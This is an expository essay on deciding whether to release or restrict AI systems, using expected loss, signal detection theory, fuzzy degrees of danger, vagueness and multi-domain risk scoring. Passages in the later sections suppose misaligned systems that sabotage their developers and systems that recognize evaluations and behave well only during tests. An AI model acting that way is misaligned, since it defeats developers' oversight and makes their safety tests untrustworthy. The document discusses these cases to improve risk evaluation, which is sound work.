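Expected harm rises with each task a system completes, from below 1 at one task to above 1 at two. The best rule is therefore to restrict any system that completes two or more, which gives a total loss of about 450 per 1,000 systems. The rule would still be a single cutoff if there were thousands of degrees of harm instead of the four here.

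An evaluator who looked only at the chance of harm above 10, and kept the 4.8% cutoff, would restrict systems that complete four or more tasks. The total loss would rise to about 738. But the chance of harm above 10 also rises with every task, so it puts the results in the same order as expected harm does. With a cutoff of 0.5%, the evaluator would restrict exactly the right systems without ever calculating an expected harm. (Someone would still have to calculate it once, to find out that 0.5% was the right cutoff.)

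This defence doesn't cover systems A, B and C, because their evidence doesn't lie on one scale. If one score with a monotone likelihood ratio had produced the posteriors for A and B from the same prior, the system with the higher score would be at least as likely as the other to exceed any given level of harm. But A is more likely than B to do harm above 10 and less likely to do harm above 50. The same kind of reversal occurs between C and each of the others. Such posteriors can arise when evaluators combine several tests, say one for everyday fraud and another for attacks on infrastructure, or when they start with different expectations about different systems. An evaluator with such posteriors has to compare expected harms, or something close to them.

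The other condition can fail too. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. If more harmful systems are also more useful, restricting them gives up more benefit as h rises. This isn't a problem if harm always exceeds benefit above some level of h. But if the most capable systems did so much good that releasing them was better again, D(h) would change sign twice. The best rule might then be to restrict systems with middling scores and release those with low or high scores.

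### Mistakes near the break-even point

Under a smooth loss function, mistakes about borderline systems add very little loss. If restricting a system has a loss of 1 and releasing it has a loss of 1.1, releasing it is only 0.1 worse. Under a step function, the same mistake is as bad as any other miss. The table compares a smooth loss function with one that steps at the break-even point, using the net error losses of 20 and 1 from the standard case.

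| True harm | Mistake | Cost under a smooth loss | Cost under a step at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Restrict | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | Release | 0.1 | 20 |
| 3 | Release | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | Release | 99 | 20 |

The step overstates the harm from missing a borderline system by a factor of two hundred and understates the harm from releasing the worst system by a factor of about five. A developer who used it to plan tests would put far too much effort into borderline systems.

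Lehmann divides the possible states into those where one action is clearly right, those where the other is clearly right, and an indifference zone around the break-even point, where the advantages and disadvantages roughly balance. Limits on the two error rates apply only outside this zone.

A developer who plans for the worst case has to leave such a gap anyway, and a smooth loss helps to choose its width, since the gap can cover any systems whose misclassification would cause only a small loss. Suppose harm is proportional to the rate of harmful output, and the break-even point, 1 unit of harm, is a rate of 1 in 1,000. The developer wants to be wrong at most 5% of the time on either side of the gap. If the gap runs from 0.9 to 1.1 units, the test needs roughly 270,000 independent trials. If it runs from 0.5 to 2, about 6,000 are enough. The wider gap means tolerating some mistakes with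 losses of up to 1 unit, which is also the loss from restricting the system without testing it at all. If running the extra 264,000 trials would add a loss of more than 1 unit, they can't be worth running.

Some losses do jump at a threshold. A company that must pay a fixed fine for any accident above a legal limit has good reason to care whether a system falls just above or just below that limit. But the harm to the people in the accident doesn't jump at the limit, so a regulator who wants to protect them shouldn't copy the company's loss function.

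### Estimating the worst outcomes

The main practical objection to using expected harm is that nobody can estimate it reliably. Rare, extreme outcomes may contribute most of the total, and we have the least data on them. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI call current estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". They consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability, but recommend that companies rely mainly on capability limits for now.

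In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to do the calculation. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in global damage per year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any figure.

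A small change in the tail can also reverse a decision. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of doing harm above 10 and otherwise does none. If harms above 10 follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α, their average is 10 × α / (α − 1).

| Tail index α | Average harm when above 10 | Expected harm | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | Release |
| 1.5 | 30 | 0.6 | Release |
| 1.16 | 72.5 | 1.45 | Restrict |
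| 1.05 | 210 | 4.2 | Restrict |

The index of 1.16 corresponds to the familiar pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the land. At that value, a third of the expected harm comes from outcomes above 10,000, which make up only about one in 3,000 of the outcomes above 10. No realistic amount of accident data would be enough to estimate their contribution precisely. At an index of 1 or below, the expected harm is infinite unless the damage has a ceiling, and it then depends on where someone sets that ceiling. Taleb criticizes yes-or-no forecasts but concedes that they are much less sensitive to this kind of error, since whether h exceeds 10 doesn't depend on how far it exceeds 10.

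This problem is serious, and a yes-or-no rule has it too. The rule depends on the harm assigned to a miss, and the 21 in the standard case is the average harm from releasing a dangerous system. If "dangerous" means harm above 10 and the harms follow a Pareto distribution, an average of 21 implies a tail index of about 1.9. Anyone who uses the 4.8% cutoff in that situation is therefore already assuming that index. If the index were 1.16, the average harm from a miss would be 72.5 and the cutoff should be about 1.4%, so the system with a 2% chance of danger should be restricted under the binary rule too. The decision based on the probability of danger is therefore no more robust than one based on expected harm, even though the probability itself can be estimated more robustly.

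Switching to a capability limit still requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues want companies to set those limits partly by asking at what level of capability the risk would become unacceptable. Anterola and colleagues come closer to avoiding a risk estimate. A model crosses their lowest limit for hacking if it can ever complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and they say they would keep this limit even if their damage figures changed. They prefer a yes-or-no boundary there because they would have to defend any particular success rate. But crossing it only triggers extra safeguards, and they don't offer it as a rule for release. To decide on release, someone still has to judge whether the likely harm outweighs the drawbacks of restriction.

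One average loss for the whole class is enough when the evidence doesn't indicate severity, as with the commuter's rain. Lehmann observed in 1959 that the loss function is perhaps the hardest part of a decision problem to specify, even when every loss is financial, so a rough average may be all anyone can defend.

An evaluator can often use evidence about severity without a precise estimate. If a system has a probability p of doing serious harm and otherwise does none, restriction is better whenever the average serious harm is above 1/p. That threshold is 20 for system A, which has a 5% chance of serious harm, and about 33 for system B, which has a 3% chance. If the evaluator knew only that B's harm would be between 50 and 500, they should still restrict it. If the range were 10 to 500, the decision would depend on how much weight to give the upper end, which a yes-or-no definition of danger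 does not specify.

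## Can a system be partly dangerous?

An evaluator can know exactly what a system would do and still not know whether to call it dangerous. In the red-team example, safe systems gave one harmful output per 10,000 prompts and dangerous ones gave at least one per 1,000. Suppose a developer runs millions of trials on a new system and finds a rate of one per 3,000. The developer already knows the rate, so more trials won't settle whether the system is dangerous. That requires deciding whether the word "dangerous" applies to rates between one per 10,000 and one per 1,000.

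Detection theory handles a different kind of doubt, in which the system belongs to one class and the evaluator doesn't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes the two kinds with the example of a boy who might be obese. People may be unable to tell by looking, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that is inconclusive, consult a chart of weight for height. He is a relative borderline case if some better method would give an answer, and an absolute borderline case if no possible method would. In an absolute case, the uncertainty comes from the concept of obesity, not from the measurements.

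A case can seem absolutely borderline, with no fact that would settle it, when it is borderline only relative to what the evaluator knows. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, for example, but the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable to someone who doesn't know this. Likewise, a system that helps with four of the five steps in making a toxin may look half dangerous to an evaluator who doesn't know that nearly everyone fails at the fifth. Evaluators should rule out this kind of ignorance before they conclude that a system is borderline.

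### Degrees of membership

Fuzzy signal detection theory is meant to handle absolute borderline cases. It builds on fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. Unlike with an ordinary set, a thing can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1. Parasuraman and colleagues give each event a degree s to which it is a signal, and each response a degree r to which it is a "yes". A mapping function turns the facts about an event into a value of s.

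Parasuraman and colleagues' main example is air traffic control. For aircraft at low cruising altitudes, US rules define a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers often act on pairs that are further apart, so the researchers replace the horizontal limit with a curve.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Ordinary signal value | Fuzzy signal value, s |
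|---|---|---|
| 0 (collision) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15.6 | 0 | 0.09 |

A 9-mile pass and a 50-mile pass are both non-events under the legal definition, although on the curve the 9-mile pass is closer to a conflict than to a non-event.

Controllers consider more than distance when judging danger. Two aircraft 8 miles apart may need urgent action if many others nearby are climbing and descending, while a pair 6 miles apart in level flight may not worry anyone. A curve based on distance alone wrongly rates the closer pair as more dangerous. Parasuraman and colleagues allow for mapping functions with more variables, including time, but they don't work one out for this example.

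### Scoring the answers

Once s and r are on the same scale, each event can be partly a hit and partly something else:

- Hit = min(s, r), the overlap between the signal and the response
- Miss = max(s − r, 0), the amount by which the response is too weak
- False alarm = max(r − s, 0), the amount by which the response is too strong
- Correct rejection = min(1 − s, 1 − r), the overlap between "not a signal" and "no"

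The four values always add up to 1, and if s and r can only be 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to the ordinary four outcomes.

Suppose a system is dangerous to degree 0.8 and an evaluator rates it 0.9. That rating counts as a hit to degree 0.8, a false alarm to degree 0.1 and a correct rejection to degree 0.1. The table gives two more examples.

| s | r | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
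|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Total: 1.5** | | **1.2** | **0.3** | **0.1** | **1.4** |

The hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, here 1.2/1.5, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of (1 − s), here 0.1/1.5, or about 7%. The miss rate has the same denominator as the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate has the same denominator as the false-alarm rate.

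If the only possible responses are "yes" and "no", then for a system that is dangerous to degree s, a "yes" is a hit to degree s and a false alarm to degree 1 − s. A "no" is a miss to degree s and a correct rejection to degree 1 − s. Restricting the first system would therefore be mostly a hit and, to a small degree, a false alarm.

This way of scoring is attractive because it gives credit for alarms that are nearly right. Suppose a car's collision alarm goes off when the driver is almost too close to the car in front. An ordinary analysis counts this as a false alarm, just as if the road had been empty, while a fuzzy analysis counts it as mostly a hit. An evaluator who flags a system just short of the official definition of "dangerous" deserves similar credit.

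### Testing the theory on people

*A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis* (Szalma and Hancock, 2013) tests whether d′, the standard measure of sensitivity, still works with fuzzy rates. d′ is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from noise, in standard deviations, so a person who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width. To check this assumption, researchers make people more or less willing to say yes and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the assumption holds, the curve becomes a straight line with a slope of 1 when both rates are converted to standard-deviation units.

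In the first experiment, six students saw a grey square for one of seven durations and rated its length with keys 1 to 7. The shortest duration and key 1 had a degree of 0, the longest duration and key 7 had a degree of 1, and the rest were evenly spaced between them. Neighbouring durations differed by 80 milliseconds in the easy version and 20 in the hard version. To change how readily the students gave high ratings, the researchers varied how many points they lost for overestimates and underestimates. They then analysed the same answers once by degrees and once after splitting the durations and ratings into two classes.

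With the fuzzy analysis, the bell-curve model fitted all six students in the hard version, five of them with curves of equal width. In the easy version, it fitted only four, two with equal widths and two with unequal widths. With the ordinary analysis, the fit depended on an arbitrary choice. In the hard version, the model fitted all six students if the middle category counted as a signal, but only four if it counted as noise.

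The fuzzy analysis also gave higher sensitivity than the ordinary one. In the hard version, its average d′ was 1.19. When the ordinary analysis counted the middle category as noise, the average was 0.56 for the four students whose data the model fitted. Szalma and Hancock suggest that the ordinary analysis loses information by forcing seven categories into two.

But some of this difference comes from the formulas. Suppose a student never looks at the screen and always presses key 4, so r is always 0.5. Over the seven durations, the hits add up to 2.5 and the values of s to 3.5, which makes the hit rate 71%. The false-alarm rate is 29%, and d′ is 1.13. Pressing keys at random gives a d′ of about 0.6. Both should be zero. The real students scored between 1.11 and 1.30, hardly better than the student who never looks. (The comparison is rough, because Szalma and Hancock estimated d′ from whole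 ROC curves.) The real students weren't just guessing, since the ordinary analysis also gave them scores above zero. But their higher fuzzy scores are not good evidence that the fuzzy method detects more of what they perceived.

Blind guessing earns no free credit when people can only answer yes or no, because it then gives equal hit and false-alarm rates. Szalma and Hancock tried yes-or-no answers in a second experiment with four new people, but could compare the fuzzy and ordinary analyses for only two of them. Those two had fuzzy d′ scores of 1.16 and 0.82, below their ordinary scores of about 1.7 and 1.1 and their fuzzy scores with seven keys. Szalma and Hancock again attribute the lower scores to lost information, this time from forcing a yes-or-no answer to a graded signal. They don't claim that the fuzzy theory is always better.

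An evaluator who rated every AI system 0.5 without reading the test results could get the same undeserved score as the student who always presses key 4. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest another measure, the correlation between s and r, which would avoid this. Ratings that never vary can't correlate with anything, and random ones have an expected correlation of zero.

### Who chooses the curve?

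The result depends on the mapping function, which the analyst chooses. Parasuraman and colleagues accept that this choice can be subjective but say that analysts can base it on measurements or statistical data. They add that ordinary cutoffs are often arbitrary too. For example, the designer of a simple thermostat decides at what temperature the heating comes on and how strongly it heats, perhaps for engineering reasons unrelated to comfort.

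That is a fair reply to someone who thinks a sharp line is objective, but drawing a curve requires many more choices than drawing a line. If another analyst gave a 9-mile pass a value of 0.3 instead of 0.65, a controller who intervened would go from mostly right to mostly wrong, although nothing about the aircraft had changed. Controllers at least agree on how to measure distance, whereas AI evaluators would first have to agree on what to measure, and then on how quickly danger rises with it.

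### Degree, probability and loss

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish degrees of membership from subjective probabilities, but the two are easily confused. *On The Theory of Fuzzy Signal Detection* (Hancock, Masalonis and Parasuraman, 2000) places signal and noise at the two ends of a continuum, with the most uncertainty in the middle. But when two aircraft are 10 miles apart, their degree of membership in the signal category (s) is 0.5, and a controller can be certain of the distance and unsure only whether to call it signal or noise.

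One of Szalma and Hancock's examples blurs the distinction between evidence of a threat and a partial threat. Insurgents have hidden roadside bombs under piles of rubbish, so Szalma and Hancock give such a pile some degree of membership in the category "signal" even when there is no bomb. But the rubbish is only evidence that a bomb may be there, and ordinary detection theory already deals with evidence. A high score on a hacking test is likewise evidence about what a system would do, and doesn't by itself make the system partly dangerous.

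The difference between possibly and partly dangerous affects whether more testing is worthwhile. Suppose one system has a 30% chance of being wholly dangerous, and another is known to be dangerous to degree 0.3. Restricting either system causes a loss of 1, while the loss from release rises linearly from 0 at degree 0 to 21 at degree 1. Releasing either system then has an expected loss of 6.3, so without more tests the developer should restrict both. A perfect test of the first system would cut its expected loss from 1 to 0.3, because the developer could release it 70% of the time. Testing the second system wouldn't reduce the loss, because its degree of danger is already known.

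The fuzzy formulas contain no priors or losses, so they don't determine what a developer should do. If we add the net losses from the standard case, 20 for a full miss and 1 for a full false alarm, releasing a system of degree s would have a net loss of 20s and restricting it a net loss of 1 − s. The developer should then restrict whenever s is above 1/21, which is the standard cutoff with a degree in place of a probability. The straight-line loss above gives the same cutoff. Under that loss, s is the harm from release divided by 21, so a developer who already has an estimate of harm gains nothing by converting it into a degree.

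The degrees can be badly misleading if harm doesn't rise linearly with s. On the air-traffic curve, a controller who ignores ten 9-mile passes has misses that total 6.5, while one who ignores an impending collision has a miss of 1. No one would think the first controller had done worse. Fuzzy scores may help compare evaluators who rate borderline systems, but deciding whether to release a system still requires calculating the expected loss over degrees of harm.

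### What makes a borderline system "dangerous"?

Philosophers have studied borderline cases mainly through the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that even a million grains don't make one. The same argument applies to danger. A system that does no harm isn't dangerous, and an extra thousandth of a unit of harm never seems to make a system dangerous, so after 21,000 such steps, it seems that a system that does 21 units of harm isn't dangerous either.

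Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular accounts of vague words: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth. Suppose everyone who uses "dangerous" properly would put the line somewhere between 1 and 10 units of harm. The three accounts then have different implications for System C from the previous section, which was certain to do 9 units.

Epistemicism holds that one step in the paradox is false, because "dangerous" has a sharp boundary, though nobody can find out where it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that, for Timothy Williamson, the boundary depends on how people are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. On this view, System C is either wholly dangerous or wholly safe, as the standard model requires. An evaluator could give a probability that it is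 dangerous, but no test of the system would change that probability. The answer also matters little, because a system just above the hidden boundary does almost exactly as much harm as one just below it.

Supervaluationists think the meaning of "dangerous" leaves the boundary open. They count a statement as true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line, and false if it is false wherever one could. "System C is dangerous" is neither, although "System C is either dangerous or not" is true. Whether a probability of danger exceeds a cutoff can be unsettled in the same way. In the earlier example with five hazardous tasks, a system that completes two of them has a 46% chance of doing half a unit of harm, a 26% chance of doing 3 units and a 0.8% chance of doing 50. Its probability of danger is about 27% if the line is at 2 units, well above the 4.8% cutoff, but 0.8% if the line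 is at 5, well below it. The expected harm is about 1.4 units wherever the line is.

Fuzzy signal detection theory fits best with the third account, on which statements can be true to a degree. At least one step in the paradox is then slightly less than true, and the small shortfalls can add up. System C's degree of 0.89 can be read as a probability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* derives a graded curve for "tall" from the chance that a person's height exceeds a variable threshold. Similarly, if the threshold for "dangerous" is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10 units of harm, the chance that it is below System C's 9 is 8/9, or 0.89. On this reading, the degree measures how readily people would call a system dangerous, not how much harm it does. A system that does 100 units of harm would have a degree of 1, only slightly higher than System C's, although it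 does about 11 times as much harm.

Treating danger as a matter of degree doesn't remove every sharp line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that a class between "true" and "false" needs boundaries of its own. On the air-traffic curve, for example, s must still reach exactly 0 at some distance.

A developer doesn't need to choose between these accounts to decide about System C, because restricting it is better whatever it is called. The word "dangerous" matters when a law or company policy depends on it, and then the burden of proof can decide a borderline case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, anyone who concedes that a ferry is borderline seaworthy also concedes that they don't know it is seaworthy. Similarly, a rule that allows release only when the developer knows a system is safe would keep a borderline system off the market. A rule that allows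 restriction only when a regulator knows the system is dangerous would allow its release, even if the developer and the regulator agreed on every fact about it.

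## What if there are several kinds of danger?

A system that would help criminals and a system that might act against its own developers are both dangerous, but the same precaution may not work for both. Filters that block harmful requests can stop a criminal from getting help. They do much less against a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because it may do harm without being asked. A developer therefore has reason to estimate the probability of each kind of danger separately.

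### The rule for many states

The developer still chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, which is now a sum over all the states:

Expected loss of an action = Σ (loss of the action in state j) × P(state j | evidence)

Corso, in *Bayesian Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives this formula for any number of states and any number of actions.

Suppose a system is benign, useful for misuse or misaligned, and the developer can release it, release it with filters or hold it back.

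| Loss | Benign | Useful for misuse | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Filtered access | 1 | 2 | 35 |
| Hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Filtered access has a loss of 1 even for a benign system, because the filters block some legitimate requests. Holding a system back always has a loss of 4, because nobody can use it.

Systems D and E each have a 20% chance of being dangerous. The danger from D would probably be misuse, and the danger from E would probably be misalignment.

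| | Benign | Useful for misuse | Misaligned | Loss: release | Loss: filtered access | Loss: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 80% | 19% | 1% | 4.2 | **1.53** | 4 |
| System E | 80% | 1% | 19% | 7.8 | 7.47 | **4** |

For D, filtered access has an expected loss of 0.80 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 × 35 = 1.53, so the developer should release it with filters. The developer should hold E back. A developer who acted on the most probable state would release both, since each is 80% likely to be benign. Corso's formula reduces to picking the most probable state only if the actions are guesses at the state and every wrong guess has the same loss.

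Only five independent numbers in the table of nine losses affect which action is best. *Decision-Target Reversal under Informative Label Missingness* (2026) notes that the best action stays the same if one adds the same amount to every action's loss in a given state, or multiplies the whole table by a positive number. One such addition for each of the three states and one multiplication leave 9 − 3 − 1 = 5 numbers. People who disagree about this table therefore have five numbers to settle, instead of the single cost ratio in the standard case.

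### Regions instead of a threshold

With two states, a single probability describes the posterior, and changing the losses only moves a cutoff. With three states, the posterior needs two numbers, and the possible posteriors fill a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) shows how losses divide this triangle into regions, one for each decision. Increasing the loss for missing a class enlarges that class's region.

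The boundaries are straight lines, because each expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities. If m is the probability that the system is useful for misuse and a is the probability that it is misaligned, then in the example:

- Release is better than filtered access when 19m + 6a < 1.
- Release is better than holding back when 5m + 10a < 1.
- Filtered access is better than holding back when m + 34a < 3.

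The three lines meet where m is 2.5% and a is 8.75%, and all three actions have an expected loss of 4 there.

If misuse is the only possible danger, the developer should release the system when m is below 5.3% and add filters when m is higher. Holding it back is never best, even if the system is certain to be useful for misuse. If misalignment is the only possible danger, the developer should release the system when a is below 10% and hold it back when a is higher. Adding filters is never best in this case.

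When both dangers are possible, their total probability may not rule out any of the three actions. Each system below has an 11% chance of being dangerous.

| Useful for misuse | Misaligned | Loss: release | Loss: filtered access | Loss: hold back | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 3.20 | 2.76 | 4 | Filtered access |
| 2.5% | 8.5% | 3.90 | 3.92 | 4 | Release |
| 1% | 10% | 4.20 | 4.41 | 4 | Hold back |

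Mistakes about D and E would matter much more than a mistake about the middle row, which is nearly a tie. Suppose an evaluator reports only that D and E are each 20% likely to be dangerous, and the developer assumes that half of all dangerous systems are misaligned. The average losses for a dangerous system are then 30 for release, 18.5 for filtered access and 4 for holding back. The developer would hold both systems back, which is right for E but adds 2.47 to the expected loss for D.

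*Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) describes this kind of merging as folding the triangle so that two of its corners become one. The fold puts some posteriors on the wrong side of a decision boundary. Merging two dangers is harmless if none of those posteriors occurs in practice.

*CATWAY* (2026) applies the same approach to a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Impossible and unsafe instructions call for the same response, but the robot keeps separate probabilities for them because carrying them out would lead to different losses. It also keeps the probabilities separate from the losses, so an operator whose priorities change doesn't have to refit the robot's estimates. Similarly, if an AI evaluator reports all three probabilities, developers can change the losses without further tests. For example, if holding a system back had a loss of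 8 instead of 4, the developer could see that E should get filtered access.

### Why one ROC curve is not enough

A two-class test has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and moving the cutoff traces an ROC curve. With three classes, an evaluator can mistake each class for either of the other two, so there are six error rates. According to *Investigation of Three-Group Classifiers to Fully Automate Detection and Classification* (Edwards, 2006), fully describing performance requires a surface with five degrees of freedom in a six-dimensional space. The five degrees of freedom correspond to the five independent numbers in a three-by-three table of losses.

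Edwards was working on software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The spots can be malignant lesions, benign lesions or not lesions at all. An existing program could separate malignant lesions from benign ones, but its developers had trained it only on real lesions, so it couldn't properly classify marks that weren't lesions. Edwards therefore treated the task as a three-class problem, even though the mathematics is much harder.

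Changing a decision criterion may have no effect on any error rate. Edwards and a colleague, Charles Metz, found settings of four of the criteria at which the fifth makes no difference. This happens when the line between two decisions lies entirely where the third decision is better than both. Part of a line can be irrelevant for the same reason. In the example, if a system has no chance of being useful for misuse and a is 8.8%, filtered access and holding back are equally good, but release is better than either.

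Researchers often summarize a two-class test by the area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. In *Optimal Allocation and Volume under Surface*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2026) study the volume under a surface, which extends this measure to more classes and is based on how often a test identifies each class correctly. With three classes, the volume runs from 1/6 to 1. They acknowledge that it has been hard to interpret. It can also hide differences that matter a great deal to a developer.

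Suppose 80% of systems are benign, 10% are useful for misuse and 10% are misaligned. A misuse test identifies every system that is useful for misuse but doesn't distinguish between the other two kinds. A misalignment test does the same for misaligned systems. Both tests have a volume of 1/2. With no test, the developer should hold every system back, for a loss of 4 each. The misuse test reduces the average loss only to 3.8, because the developer must still hold back all the remaining systems, one in nine of which is misaligned. The misalignment test reduces it to 1.4, because the developer can release all the remaining systems with filters.

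### When any one danger is enough

The three states in the example exclude one another, but a real system could be both misaligned and useful for misuse. It could also be dangerous in several domains, such as biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research. With a yes-or-no answer in each of five domains, there are 32 possible states, and the developer would need to assign a loss to every action in each state. Keeping a profile with one result per domain, and restricting a system if any result is bad enough, is easier.

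This "any one is enough" rule makes false alarms accumulate. If five tests each flag 5% of safe systems, and their errors are independent, the chance that a safe system fails at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

To bring the overall rate back to 5%, each test can flag only about 1% of safe systems. The stricter cutoffs let through more of the dangerous systems. If scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier chemistry and hacking example, the chance of catching a system that is dangerous in one of the five domains falls from 71% to 40%.

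The 23% figure is probably too high for real systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI capabilities tend to rise together and that assuming independence is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. If all five tests always gave false alarms on the same systems, the overall false-alarm rate would be 5%.

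The rule can also be too lenient. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of being dangerous in each of five domains, and each danger would do 21 units of harm. Every domain is below the standard case's 4.8% cutoff, so a developer who checks them one at a time would release the system. But the expected harm is 5 × 0.02 × 21 = 2.1, more than twice the loss of 1 from restricting it. A developer who sets a limit for each domain also needs to check the total expected harm.

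### When harm needs several things at once

Some harms require a combination of conditions. For a system to sabotage its developer, it must be able to do so (capability), tend to try (propensity) and have the necessary access (opportunity). Engineers represent such combinations in a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. In a fault tree, an OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them are necessary. A fault tree for AI might have an OR gate joining several domains, with an AND gate inside each.

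Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has the capability, a 20% chance that it has the propensity and a 10% chance that it has the opportunity. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 1%. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 10%, the smallest of the three probabilities. With the standard case's cutoff of 4.8%, the developer should release the system at 1% and restrict it at 10%. Some dependence is plausible, since a more capable system may be better at finding opportunities.

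The probability that several conditions all hold is at most that of the least likely one, however the conditions depend on each other. If an evaluator can show that the chance of capability is at most 1%, the chance of sabotage is also at most 1%, and the evaluator doesn't need to test propensity. This is useful because a system that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop raised concerns about systems being aware of evaluations.

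A developer could also restrict a system only when separate tests for capability, propensity and opportunity all come back positive. Suppose each test detects its condition 90% of the time, gives a false positive 5% of the time and errs independently of the others. The rule then misses 27% of the systems that meet all three conditions, compared with 10% for a single test. But it produces few false alarms, since a system with the capability and opportunity but no propensity tests positive on all three only 4% of the time.

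Combining the posterior probabilities is better than combining the verdicts. If the three conditions are independent and their posteriors are 90%, 90% and 30%, there is a 24% chance that all three hold. The developer should therefore restrict the system even if the propensity test came back negative.

### General recognition theory

Using several scores also raises the question of whether the cutoff for one should depend on the others. Ashby and Townsend's general recognition theory (1986) extends signal detection theory to evidence with more than one dimension. *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory* (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory with photographs of faces that vary in gender and in how happy or sad they look. Each time a person sees a face, the impression is a point on a plane, with perceived gender on one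 axis and perceived emotion on the other. Repeated viewings of the same face produce a cloud of points. The person divides the plane into regions and gives a different answer in each.

The theory distinguishes three ways in which the dimensions can be independent.

- Perceptual independence concerns repeated viewings of one face. It fails if, on the occasions when the face looks more feminine than usual, it also tends to look sadder.
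- Perceptual separability concerns different faces. It fails if a man's smile looks happier than the same smile on a woman.
- Decisional separability concerns the boundary between answers. It fails if the viewer needs less evidence of happiness to call a woman happy than to call a man happy.

An evaluator has decisional separability if they use the same hacking cutoff regardless of a system's biology score. This is simple and looks fair, but it can waste evidence. Suppose, in the chemistry and hacking example with biology in place of chemistry, that some systems saw the test questions during training, which raised both scores and gave them a correlation of 0.8 within each class. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, a cutoff on the hacking score alone still catches 64% of the hacking-dangerous systems. Subtracting 0.8 times the biology score from the hacking score before applying a cutoff catches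 95%, because a high biology score suggests that the system had seen the questions and that its hacking score is inflated.

But the adjusted rule catches only 16% of systems that average 2 on both tests, because it treats their high scores as a sign of leaked questions. Jackson and colleagues' point about correlated capabilities suggests that the scores may instead rise together because of real ability. If so, the adjustment would miss some of the most dangerous systems. The evaluator has to find out why the scores are correlated before using one to correct the other.

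People's answers alone may not show why two dimensions interact. Soto and colleagues say that traditional ways of fitting the theory can't clearly separate a change in what people perceive from a change in the standard they apply, and recommend fitting one model to many people at once. The same problem could arise with human reviewers of AI systems. If they rate hacking ability as more alarming in systems that also know a lot of biology, the biology knowledge may have changed how they perceive the hacking ability or just the standard they judge it by.

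The theory also becomes harder to apply as the number of profiles grows. Most experiments use two dimensions with two levels each, which makes four stimuli. Soto and colleagues note that experiments with three levels each, which makes nine stimuli, usually take several sessions because people need so much practice. Five domains with three levels each would produce 243 profiles.

### Can one score cover every domain?

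A regulator who wants to compare systems may prefer one score to a profile. Suppose three systems have the following scores out of 10.

| | Biology | Cyber | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| System F | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| System G | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| System H | 2 | 2 | 1 |

F and G both score higher than H in every domain, so both are more dangerous than H however one weighs the domains. This method, called ranking by dominance, can't rank F against G. If scores in different domains were independent and had no ties, one of two randomly chosen systems would dominate the other 1/4 of the time with three domains and 1/16 of the time with five. Correlated capabilities make dominance more common, especially between a new model and a much older one.

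Weights always produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on who sets them. With equal weights, F averages 4.3 and G averages 5. If biology gets half the weight and the other two domains a quarter each, F averages 5.25 and G averages 4.5. Setting weights requires value judgments, such as how to compare deaths in an epidemic with money lost to hackers, and someone could reasonably object to weights for that reason. But a regulator who restricts F and releases G, when restriction costs the same for both, has already judged that F's biology score matters more than G's lead in the other two domains.

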